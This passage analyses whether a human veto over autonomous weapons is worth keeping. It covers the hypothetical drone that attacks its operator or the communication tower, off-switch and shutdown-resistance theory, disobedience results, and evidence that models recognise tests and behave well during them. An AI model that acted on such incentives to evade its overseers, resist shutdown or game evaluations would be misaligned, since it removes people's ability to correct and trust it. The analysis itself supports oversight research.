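None of this happened, so the story is not evidence of how any real drone has behaved. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the society added a correction to its website on 2 June. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* reports that Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, said the service had conducted no such simulations and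 that Hamilton's comments had probably been taken out of context. The War Zone noted that a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at the Florida base where Hamilton worked. But Hamilton himself said that nobody had run the experiment or needed to "in order to realize that this is a plausible outcome".

As a thought experiment, the drone story describes a badly specified objective. The drone conceals nothing and does exactly what earns it points. Wood also reads the story as an alignment problem, though he expects testing to find such faults before a weapon enters service. He thinks critics of autonomous weapons slightly missed the point when they cited it as a reason to require meaningful human control, because the drone already had an operator who could stop each attack. The story also bears on the value of a human check, because the operator's power to refuse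 gave the drone a reason to attack the operator.

The War Zone asked how the drone could have fired if it needed human input before every strike, and whether it could rewrite its own rules. The story makes sense even if the drone could not rewrite its rules, provided it could fire whenever it did not receive a refusal. It could then fire if the operator was dead or the radio link was broken. If it could fire only after receiving an approval, destroying the tower would have left it unable to fire. The War Zone also asked why the designers had relied on deducting points instead of making an attack on friendly forces impossible, for instance by fencing off an area in the software, and whether a separate switch could have disabled the weapons.

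### Why a veto can become an obstacle

Suppose Hamilton's drone finds 20 missile sites and the operator forbids it to strike four of them. At one point per site destroyed, the drone scores 16 if it obeys and 20 if it silences the operator. A ten-point penalty for killing the operator reduces the score for doing so to 10, but the drone can still score 20 by destroying the communication tower the operator uses. The engineers can penalize that too, but they then have to anticipate other ways the drone could avoid the operator's orders, such as flying out of radio range.

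They could instead award points only for strikes that the operator has approved. The drone would then score zero if it silenced the operator. But it would still score 20 if the operator approved all 20 requests, so it would have a reason to make every request look convincing. Alternatively, they could keep the point for each site destroyed and add a point for each refusal that the drone obeys. The drone would then gain nothing by silencing or persuading the operator, but it could collect extra points by proposing hospitals, which the operator is sure to refuse. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises research on both problems. If people keep interrupting a system that learns from rewards, it may start to dodge the interruptions or to provoke them, and engineers can rule out both habits only with certain learning algorithms.

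*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the general argument. A robot can act at once, bypassing the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The action has value U, and switching off has value zero. If the robot treats the human as part of the environment, who permits the action with probability *p* regardless of its merits, the expected value of waiting is *p* × U. When U is positive, this is less than the value of acting at once unless permission is certain. For example, if a drone has a fixed score of one point per strike and its operator permits 80 per cent of strikes, its expected score is 0.8 points if it asks and 1 point if it does not.

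The result changes if the robot is trying to serve the human but does not know whether the action will do so. Suppose the drone is 60 per cent sure that a vehicle is a truck and not an ambulance. Its objective assigns a value of 10 to destroying a truck and −10 to destroying an ambulance. Firing without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. Asking an officer who can always tell the difference has an expected value of 6, because the officer will stop every attack on an ambulance. The drone therefore does better by keeping the officer's veto, which gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build machines that are uncertain about their objectives.

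But officers make mistakes. If the officer is right 80 per cent of the time, asking is worth 4, still more than the 2 from firing at once. If the drone is 95 per cent sure of its target, however, firing at once is worth 9 and asking only 7.5. When the two mistakes are equally bad, as in this example, asking is better only if the officer's chance of being right is higher than the drone's confidence in its target. If destroying an ambulance counts as −100, asking is again better, by 6.6 to 4.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car carrying a toddler, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

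This is a problem for the performance argument. A machine whose software estimates that it makes fewer errors than its officers could have a reason to bypass the human check even if it shared its commander's objective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related result that, when the human is imperfect, the machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original off-switch result depends on the machine already trying to serve the human's interests, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. If a drone is pursuing some other goal, its uncertainty about what the officer wants gives no protection.

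A very large penalty for disobedience does not fully solve the problem either. *The Law of Stop* reports a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that the penalty must be infinitely larger than any reward for the task to ensure that disobedience is never worthwhile. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all the usual conditions for accepting correction in every setting where the machine can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. Both lines of work lead to a proposal to rank the objectives, so that the machine considers the mission only after it has satisfied the rule about stopping. The ranking works only if the machine has a safe state to stop in, so a drone ordered to stop while carrying a live warhead over a town needs somewhere safe to go.

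Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, extends the argument to machines with good objectives. He considers an agent with a settled goal, meaning that it treats the goal as final and expects to learn nothing from being overruled. Any chance of a harmful override lowers the expected success of such a goal, whatever the goal is. A machine that aims at human welfare would not kill the people who hold the veto, but it could still make them less likely to use it. Clark lists several ways a machine could deal with a veto, including removing the people who hold it, influencing them, becoming indispensable to them and complying. The machine's choice depends on how much each option would set back its goal, so it complies if doing so would set the goal back only a little.

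### What the machine must know and be able to do

A machine may have a reason to resist its operator but be unable to act on it. The drones in Ukraine that steer themselves over the last stretch of an attack may have a fixed objective, but they have no model of the person who launched them and cannot affect that person's decisions. A drone would resist only if something had first linked its operator's refusals to lower scores. Training in a simulator could create that link by trial and error if the simulator included an operator the drone could shoot, even if the drone had no concept of an operator. Outside the simulator, the drone could not learn from thousands of attempts at killing its operator, so it would need to understand its surroundings well enough to predict what doing so would achieve.

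The system would also need a way to weaken the veto whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. An armed drone near its own base could fire at the operator. Software that only ranks targets for a headquarters could not, but it could choose which pictures officers see and when. Bengio and colleagues list abilities that would help a system escape control, including planning, deceiving people, predicting what people believe, recognising a test and disabling monitors. By February 2026, researchers had observed rudimentary forms of such abilities in the laboratory. They also stress that what a system can do depends heavily on the access and permissions people grant it. An army could, for example, prevent the software that proposes targets from also controlling the officer's screen.

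Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that having a goal does not show that a machine will resist being switched off. A machine may have many goals, some of which conflict with staying in operation, so predicting resistance requires assumptions about what the goals are and how much weight each has. Its preferences may also depend on what people ask. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something he has found on a walk, but he drops it when told to. A drone could prefer destroying a missile site to leaving it alone, but prefer to hold fire once the operator refuses permission.

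Thorstad is mainly arguing against predictions of human extinction, which require far more than one drone evading one officer. But his objection also applies to weapons, because the fact that a drone has an objective does not show that it will attack its operator. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that randomly chosen desires would produce only biases towards certain choices, and no reliable bias towards survival. Clark replies that his own result does not depend on choosing goals at random, but he concedes a point similar to Thorstad's, that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". Clark's argument also does not apply to a machine whose preferences leave some outcomes unranked, and one leading proposal tries to make machines accept shutdown by giving them such preferences.

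For Hamilton's drone, simple arithmetic provides part of what Thorstad asks for. The drone's only goal is to earn points, and the refusals deprive it of four. Designers who know how they have scored a weapon can do this calculation before they build it, but not for a goal that emerged in training without their knowledge.

### Whether software can have goals

Some people object to describing a drone as having goals, because it runs software and software wants nothing. On this view, saying that a drone "decided" to kill its operator treats a machine as a person. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking officer in the US military, asked how anyone would know "what is in the vehicle's mind", and added that this presumed people could build a vehicle with a mind at all, according to The War Zone. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* observes that vocabulary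 also differs by profession, with AI researchers talking about alignment and reward hacking while diplomats talk about norms and accountability.

The argument applies even to systems without minds. Shah and colleagues define a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well, even if the system neither represents the goal nor desires to achieve it. A heat-seeking missile has no desires, but it turns whenever the aircraft turns, so the pilot is right to expect it to keep coming. An officer with a veto similarly needs to know what the drone will tend to bring about if nobody stops it.

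A better objection is that this makes goals too easy to find. Many goals fit any record of behaviour, and an observer can describe almost any machine as good at something. The drone that attacked the convoy might have learned to attack convoys, vehicles that drive close together, or whatever is in front of the last truck. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* accepts that nobody can conclusively show which goal, if any, a system has learned. Clark agrees that the formal measures of goal-directedness show only that some objective describes the behaviour well.

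Engineers can still distinguish a tendency towards an outcome from an ordinary bug by blocking one route to the outcome and seeing whether the system takes another. The F-22s' computers failed at the date line, and that fault would not have crashed them some other way if the pilots had stayed on one side. When Hamilton's imaginary drone was blocked from getting its points one way, it used another to reach the same result. If engineers saw it do this with many different obstacles, they could predict that it would get around the next one too, whether or not they thought it had a mind.

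This reply is enough for a badly specified objective or a misgeneralised goal, since both are dangerous as soon as the machine tends reliably towards the wrong outcome. It is not enough for a concealed goal, which must also persist over time. A drone with a badly specified objective could attack an ambulance without any plan, but to hide such attacks for years it would need a goal that stayed the same through software updates, new missions and changes of officer.

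## What a human check is worth when the machine's errors are not random

An army deciding whether to drop the human check will rarely know whether its weapon has a concealed goal. It can still work out how likely such a goal would have to be for the check to prevent more deaths than it causes.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a weapon carries out 10,000 engagements in a year (all figures in this example are invented). If the weapon is faithful and fires without approval, it causes 100 wrongful deaths. If an officer must approve each shot, the total rises to 150, because the officer's delays and mistaken refusals cause more deaths than the vetoes prevent. As with the missile battery, these totals include people who die because the weapon did not fire in time. The check on a faithful weapon therefore adds 50 deaths a year, so the performance argument is correct in this case and the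 army should drop the check.

Now let *p* be the probability that the weapon is misaligned and acts on its own goal during the year. Let *L* be the number of extra people who die if it does so unchecked, and *c* the share of those deaths that the check prevents. Assume that in every other respect the weapon performs like a faithful one. The expected number of deaths is then

- without the check: 100 + *pL*
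- with the check: 150 + *p*(1 − *c*)*L*

The check saves lives on balance when *pcL* is greater than 50. The break-even probability, above which the army should keep the check, is therefore

*p* = 50 / (*cL*)

Suppose a misaligned weapon would kill 10,000 people. If the check prevents 30 per cent of those deaths, the break-even probability of misalignment is 50/3,000, or 1.7 per cent. If it prevents only 5 per cent, the break-even probability rises to 10 per cent. If it prevents none, no probability of misalignment justifies the check. The share of deaths prevented, *c*, depends on what the officer knows, how much time there is and whether a refusal stops the weapon.

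The less often a misaligned weapon would strike, the higher the break-even probability of misalignment. If the weapon serves for ten years and a misaligned one would strike only once in that time, the check results in 500 deaths before the weapon is retired. Over the whole ten years, the better check then breaks even at a 17 per cent probability of misalignment, and the weaker one only if misalignment is certain.

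Analysts of public safety use the same method. An article in Slate illustrates it with a warning sign at a dangerous bend in a road. The sign's benefit is the chance of an accident, multiplied by the harm the accident would do and by the share of the risk that the sign removes. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) applies these variables, along with the cost of the measure, to security against terrorism. A break-even figure is useful because analysts only need to judge whether the true probability is higher or lower than that figure. For terrorism, they can consult a record of past attacks, but no army has such a record for misaligned weapons, so any estimate of *p* has to draw on how AI systems behave elsewhere.

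### Rare errors at the worst moments

The formula does not include the misaligned weapon's error rate, because that rate is a poor predictor of how many people the weapon will kill. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 engagements are critical, perhaps because they happen near the border of a neutral country that a wrong shot would bring into the war. An error in one of these kills 1,000 people, and an error anywhere else kills one.

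Suppose a weapon is used in 10,000 engagements a year and errs at random in one of every 1,000. It makes about ten errors a year, with about a 1 per cent chance that any of them falls in a critical engagement. If an ordinary error kills one person and an error in a critical engagement kills 1,000, the expected number of deaths is about 20 a year. A misaligned weapon might make only one error all year but choose a critical engagement for it, killing fifty times as many people with a tenth of the error rate.

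This clustering also suggests having an officer approve only the ten critical engagements. If delay did equal harm in every engagement, the delays from this check would cause one death every twenty years, and the break-even probability would fall from 1.7 per cent to less than 0.002 per cent. In practice the army would have to know beforehand which engagements were critical, and a misaligned weapon could pick one that the army had classed as routine. Critical engagements may also be those in which delay does most harm, as when missiles are flying towards a city. Checking only critical engagements suits targets that are few, important and unlikely to move, such as a command post.

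### Copies that fail together

Missile batteries have different crews, but they may all run the same software. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016), a former Pentagon official, considers this one of the main differences between autonomous weapons and those that need a person's approval. He writes that a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every identical weapon, whereas people tend to make different errors. He thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same mistake in the same way. An autonomous fleet might therefore fail less often than human crews and still be more dangerous, because all of it could fail at once.

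Scharre is concerned with malfunctions, hacking and unforeseen conditions. A misaligned goal would spread in the same way, since copies of a trained model share whatever goal the training produced. The copies could act together without communicating if they all responded to the same event, such as the outbreak of a major war.

Correlation of this kind can leave the average unchanged. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of attacking its own side. The average is one such drone a year, whether or not the failures are linked. If they are independent, the army will almost certainly discover the problem within ten years, because the chance of no case in that time is about 1 in 22,000. If either all the drones fail together or none do, the chance of ten years without a case is 99 per cent, so the army would very likely still be unaware of the danger.

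The harm may not be proportional to the number of drones either. An army can shoot down one stray drone, but it might lose the war if 1,000 went astray at once. *L* therefore has to cover the whole fleet. If each of the 1,000 drones could kill ten people, the loss would be the 10,000 deaths in the example.

A human check can limit this kind of loss even when it fails to prevent the first shot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries with human operators shot down a British Tornado and, just over a week later, a US Navy fighter, killing everyone aboard. The war saw only 11 Patriot engagements, including these two, although the army had deployed 60 batteries and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. After the loss of the Tornado, the army kept its batteries on standby so that they would not fire automatically. Scharre credits the operators with preventing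 single incidents from becoming mass killings of friendly crews.

That judgement concerns what would otherwise have happened, and he applies it mainly to the Tornado. The cause of the second incident was so unusual that he thinks it probably would not have recurred. The operators also had time to intervene between failures. If copies of a misaligned weapon all attacked within the same minute, stopping the later shots would save far fewer people.

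### A robot with a reason to ask

The check would prevent much more if the weapon had an incentive to preserve it. In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure what people want has such an incentive, and its strength depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a strike is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, and the robot cannot tell which. Striking at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who always judges correctly, only the good strikes go ahead, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The person's veto therefore adds 6, which is the expected harm from bad strikes.

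Now suppose that the person wrongly refuses a share *e* of the good strikes and wrongly approves the same share of the bad ones. The value of asking becomes

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 30 = 8 − 14*e*

This is greater than 2 when *e* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A bad strike does so much harm that the robot does better by asking even someone whose judgement is only a little better than a coin toss.

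Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by asking a perfectly rational person, however confident it is that the act is good. For people who err, they assume that the robot's belief about the value of the act follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of asking is then

Δ = σ² × *s* − |μ| × *k*

where *s* measures how steeply the person's chance of approval rises with the value of the act, and *k* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty strengthens the robot's reason to ask, provided that the person approves good acts more readily than bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

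A robot that is overconfident about what people want is hard to correct, but one that is too uncertain achieves little for them, so designers cannot simply maximize its uncertainty. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss of usefulness grew faster when the robot had more available actions, which is a concern for a weapon that must choose among many targets. They also note a limitation of their model, which treats the person as the robot's only source of information about its objective. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

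None of this applies to a misaligned weapon, because the robot's goal in the game is to satisfy the person's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that there is no "inherent" misalignment between the two. A robot with a fixed goal of its own learns nothing useful from a refusal. Asking can therefore only hinder its goal, as with the drone that gets a fixed score per strike, however good the person's judgement is.

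One could try to reward such a robot for keeping its supervisor. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tests this in a small simulated world where an agent, the "child", earns a reward of its own and another for serving the requests of a "mother" who can interrupt it. When the child could also disable her, it was better off doing so unless the reward for serving a request was at least 82 per cent of its own reward. The exact figure is specific to that simulation, but the reward for serving requests generally has to rise with whatever the child can earn alone, and an army that does not know its weapon's goal cannot know how large that reward must be.

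*The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems about designing agents that leave their shutdown button alone. The theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent people from pressing the button, or to make them press it, even when they have to give something up to do so. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI system learns from its rewards to ask when the risk is high and act alone when it is low. The system does not have to be uncertain about what people want, but its willingness to ask comes from training, and a misaligned weapon is one whose training has gone wrong.

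### When disobedience helps

Even a machine that shares its owner's aims may do better by disobeying. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a person who gives orders and a robot that chooses each time whether to follow them. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows exactly what it is, so the robot must infer it from the orders. They prove that if the person sometimes gives a mistaken order, a robot that acts on its best estimate of what the person wants will achieve more on average than one that always obeys. More frequent mistakes increase the eventual gain but also slow the robot's learning.

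This supports the performance argument's premise that a human check adds errors of its own. But the proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. In simulations where people cared about ten features of each action, robots that knew only some of those features obeyed less than they should have. They could do worse than a robot that always obeyed, which Milli and colleagues call "rebellion regret". Robots that also tracked irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed one that always obeyed.

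Suppose an officer forbids a drone to strike a truck because prisoners are aboard. The drone's software tracks a vehicle's type, speed and weapons but has no variable for its passengers, so the order may not fit any preference the software can represent. If so, the software will treat the order as a mistake and the drone will fire. The drone would then disobey because the officer has information the software lacks, which is when the veto is most useful.

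Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect such gaps. The robot obeys its first orders, ten in their simulation, and records how often its own estimate would have led it to the same action. If it would often have disagreed, it is probably missing something and should keep obeying. In the simulation, this rule improved results for robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, robots should err on the side of obedience. But their test is designed to detect ignorance, and a weapon with a concealed goal could pass it by agreeing with the officer until the test ended.

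### Orders that may be false

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth challenges the off-switch result even for machines whose goals match people's. He imagines a robot assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. The robot believes the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If it asks first, there is a 90 per cent chance that she approves, and an approved booking is worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 40.5, so her veto adds only half a point over booking at once.

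If there is a chance ε that her answer does not reflect what she wants, because the line is bad or she is deceiving herself, the value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε is above 1.2 per cent, the robot books without asking. The robot in the earlier example kept asking until the person was wrong 43 per cent of the time. Both robots are trying to serve a person, but they start with different beliefs about how good the act is and how much harm a mistake would do.

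The off-switch game was attractive because designers did not have to write down exactly what people want. Neth replies that designers would still have to specify the robot's initial beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard. A robot with bad initial beliefs could ignore a refusal and still be acting rationally given those beliefs.

In war, the chance of a false signal is probably not small. The enemy has good reason to forge an order to hold fire, or to feed the officer false information so that a genuine order is mistaken. Codes can authenticate the order, but they cannot show that the officer was not deceived. Training a weapon to watch for such deception may also lead it to treat an officer's sincere refusal as suspect.

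Neth also questions whether machines will always value information. The theorem behind the off-switch result assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. In many realistic cases, following that rule exactly takes too much computation. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, as designers of a weapon might want, can prefer not to ask because the answer could mislead it. Even a robot that values information could ask its owner and then go ahead despite the owner's objection.

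Neth's argument removes the guarantee of deference but does not show that refusals would be common. The threshold of 1.2 per cent is for a robot that is already 90 per cent sure and has little to lose from a mistake, whereas a mistaken strike can do great harm. Neth replies that a single failure could be irreversible, and that people send misleading signals too often to assume that failures would be extremely rare. For an army, the danger is greatest when a weapon is overconfident about its targets.

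### Whether a large enough loss justifies any check

A critic could object that the break-even formula lets anyone defend a nearly useless check by imagining a bigger disaster. If *L* is the whole human population, a check that prevents 5 per cent of the loss breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 8 million, and nobody can show that the true probability is lower than that.

Mueller and Stewart make a similar complaint about US spending on domestic security, which rose by more than a trillion dollars in total over the decade after the September 2001 attacks. In an abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2011), they accuse officials of "probability neglect" and say that they concentrated on worst cases, added probabilities instead of multiplying them, and exaggerated what terrorists could do. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and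 Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) remind politicians that money spent on one danger is not available for others.

The complaint is fair when somebody has made up the loss to win the argument. An honest estimate of *L* starts with what the weapon can do. Scharre lists the relevant facts, including its ammunition, range and rate of fire, how long it can go on before a person intervenes, and how many copies are in service. These facts limit *L*, since a thousand quadcopters carrying one grenade each, for example, cannot kill everyone on Earth.

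The weapons might still start a war that kills far more people than their grenades could, especially during a crisis between nuclear powers. But the formula must then use the chance that a weapon is misaligned, acts at such a moment and sets off the war, which is much lower than the chance of misalignment alone. A 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths adds 100 expected deaths, while a 1 in 100 million chance of a billion deaths adds only ten. Very large losses dominate the calculation only if their probability falls more slowly than their size grows. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities with any confidence, so a case for the check that depends on them is weak. The case in the example depends on a 1.7 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths, which people can at least discuss using evidence.

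Anyone who counts the rare disasters that the weapon might cause should also count those that waiting for human approval might cause. If waiting raised the chance of losing a war by a tenth of a percentage point, and defeat would lead to a million deaths, the check would cause another 1,000 deaths on average. The break-even probability in the example would then rise from 1.7 to 35 per cent.

### Comparing the check with other safeguards

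The formula also overstates the value of the human check by comparing it with no safeguard at all. An army could instead limit the damage a weapon can do. Scharre compares two existing weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose location the crew knows or suspects. The Israeli Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours looking for a radar, but it can hit only one because it destroys itself in the attack. A drone that carried several missiles and chose its own targets could keep attacking until it had fired them all.

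Limits on ammunition and flight time work regardless of the weapon's goal, if the weapon cannot alter them. If such limits reduced the possible deaths from 10,000 to 1,000, the break-even probability for the better check would rise from 1.7 to 17 per cent. But a battery with few missiles will let drones through in a massed attack.

A person adds less to another safeguard the more the two overlap. Suppose that a lock disarms the weapon outside a set area and so prevents 20 per cent of the 10,000 deaths. If an officer then prevents 30 per cent of the remaining 8,000, the break-even probability for keeping the officer is 2.1 per cent. If the officer mostly stops attacks that the lock would have stopped anyway, and saves only 1,000 people whom the lock would not, the break-even probability rises to 5 per cent.

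The same problem affects the most tempting alternative, a second AI system that approves each shot in a fraction of a second. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software security, argues that a model that tends to leave a certain flaw in its code also tends to miss that flaw when it checks the code. It cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. A majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

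Buying the second system from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. In the same study, models used to grade others overrated those weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

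Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that auditors should measure how models behave together, because counting their developers may overstate how different the models are. Engineers may be able to reduce how often models fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) looks for ways to train several models on the same data so that they are rarely all wrong at once.

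All of these studies concern mistakes, and none tested weapons or models with hidden goals. A copy of the same weapon would be a poor guard against a hidden goal, since it would probably have that goal too. A model from another company might share many of the weapon's blind spots and still have no reason to help it. The evidence is therefore a stronger argument against relying on a second machine to catch mistakes than against relying on one to catch a hidden goal.

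The army could also stop the machine from choosing targets at all. Suppose a loyal crew choosing every target would cause 300 wrongful deaths a year, three times as many as the faithful machine causes alone. This arrangement would remove the risk of losing 10,000 lives to a misaligned machine. The best arrangement now depends on the probability of misalignment and the share of the loss that a check on the machine would prevent.

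| Share of the loss that the check prevents | Machine alone is best | Machine with human check is best | Crew choosing targets is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Below 2% | Never | Above 2% |
| 30% | Below 1.7% | 1.7% to 2.1% | Above 2.1% |
| 90% | Below 0.6% | 0.6% to 15% | Above 15% |

If a human check prevents only 5 per cent of the loss, the army should either trust the machine or stop it from choosing targets. A check that prevents 30 per cent is the best choice only within a range of less than half a percentage point. An army that suspects its weapon is misaligned has better reason to stop it from choosing targets than to have an officer approve its proposals, unless the officer can stop most of what a misaligned weapon might do.

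## What testing shows about a machine that may conceal its goals

To use the break-even calculations, an army must estimate how likely its weapon is to be misaligned. Testing is the obvious way to get that estimate, and it also gives defenders of the performance argument their best reply. They can argue that if trials reveal dangerous behaviour before a weapon enters service, engineers can correct it, so the army does not need an officer to guard against it.

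In his article on Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone, Wood considers what would have happened if the Air Force really had run the simulation and the drone had attacked its operator. He writes that the drone would certainly have failed the review that Directive 3000.09 requires, and the engineers would have had more work to do. Finding such behaviour is one of the main reasons for testing. Wood also warns that manufacturers will hide bad results if each one leads to calls to cancel the project. A company that knew about the F-22's fault at the date line, for example, could have hidden it by keeping the aircraft away from the line. Hill and Gerras similarly want testing to settle whether machines outperform experts.

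This is a good reply for Hamilton's drone, which conceals nothing. It earns the same points on a test range as in a war, so it would attack its operator in either place. Wood concedes that testing "is never really complete" because enemies keep looking for ways to undermine weapons, but he does not consider a weapon that recognises a test and behaves well for that reason.

Some proposed tests might encourage the wrong behaviour. Wood describes two benchmarks from Andrew Hill and Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College. One places a robot in a situation for which it is poorly organised or equipped, to see whether it finds new ways of fighting. The other tests for justified disobedience, where a machine departs from its orders to achieve a greater aim. Wood counts the drone that attacks its operator as a clear failure, but he notes that its behaviour is also a step towards meeting these benchmarks.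 Training a weapon to do well on them may teach it to treat an officer's refusal as an obstacle to overcome.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon completes 3,000 independent trials without a wrongful shot. If its true failure rate is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 0.1 per cent. The army can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. At that upper limit, 10,000 engagements a year would result in about ten wrongful shots.

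The bound holds only if the trials resemble the weapon's actual use. In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 engagements were critical, so 3,000 trials drawn at random from a typical year would include about three critical ones. Three successes in three attempts rule out, with the same confidence, only failure rates above 63 per cent. The weapon could pass every trial and still fail in half of its critical engagements. The army could lower the bound for critical engagements to 0.1 per cent by staging 3,000 of them, but only if the weapon behaves in a staged engagement as it would in a real one.

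A misaligned weapon may not. The army then has to ask how much a passed test should change its mind. Suppose it starts with a 5 per cent probability that the weapon is misaligned, that a faithful weapon always passes, and that a misaligned one passes with probability *q*. After a pass, the probability of misalignment is

0.05*q* / (0.05*q* + 0.95)

If a misaligned weapon passes the test 90 per cent of the time, the probability that a weapon that passes is misaligned is about 4.5 per cent, hardly lower than before the test. If a misaligned weapon passes only 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls to about 0.5 per cent. In the earlier example, an officer who could prevent 30 per cent of the deaths was worth keeping if the probability of misalignment was above 1.7 per cent. The test would therefore have to catch about two-thirds of misaligned weapons before a pass justified removing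 that officer.

Repeating the test helps only if a misaligned weapon has a new chance of failing each time. If that chance is 10 per cent, ten passes would lower the probability that the weapon is misaligned to 1.8 per cent. But if nine in ten misaligned weapons can recognise any trial and always behave well in one, those weapons will pass every test, and the probability will stay at about 4.5 per cent however many trials the army runs.

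Researchers can get some idea of *q* by building misaligned systems on purpose and checking whether the usual tests catch them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the goals its makers intend, recently failed to distinguish such systems, including one called Hacker-Opus, from the models that companies sell. A weapon that became misaligned by accident might be easier or harder to catch, but an army should not assume that *q* is low.

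### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can search that reasoning for remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment." Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, did this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The share of alignment tests in which OpenAI's o3 made such a remark rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over part of the model's training.

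OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) explains that the training was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests. On tests of ability, the model made none of the same remarks throughout. It also thought more and more about how its work might be graded or monitored, even in tasks where its reasoning did not get longer. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Hobbhahn of Apollo, reports that the model looked for the script that would score it. In a separate, short training run, Hobbhahn adds, the researchers removed every example in which the model mentioned a test, and the remarks still became more common. He expects the same to happen to anyone who trains models in this way, so a weapons supplier could not rely on removing such examples from its training data.

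A model's remarks about being tested are also a poor measure of how often it recognises a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked two of Anthropic's models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test without prompting in only 2.3 per cent of cases, against 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5, according to Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. Anyone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

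Other models now mention tests more openly. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models, and in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which also did so much more often than its predecessor. Transformer reported that Apollo had tested Astra and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". In terms of the formula, Apollo thought *q* might be close to 100 per cent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment at all because the model mentioned tests so often.

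All these measurements come from language models. The software that steers a drone over the last stretch of an attack probably cannot recognize a trial, so the main worry is whether its trials cover enough conditions. A more capable weapon would have many clues that it was being tested. On a range, nobody shoots back and the targets are often empty vehicles. A weapon that navigates by satellite also has its own coordinates, which may be enough to identify the test range.

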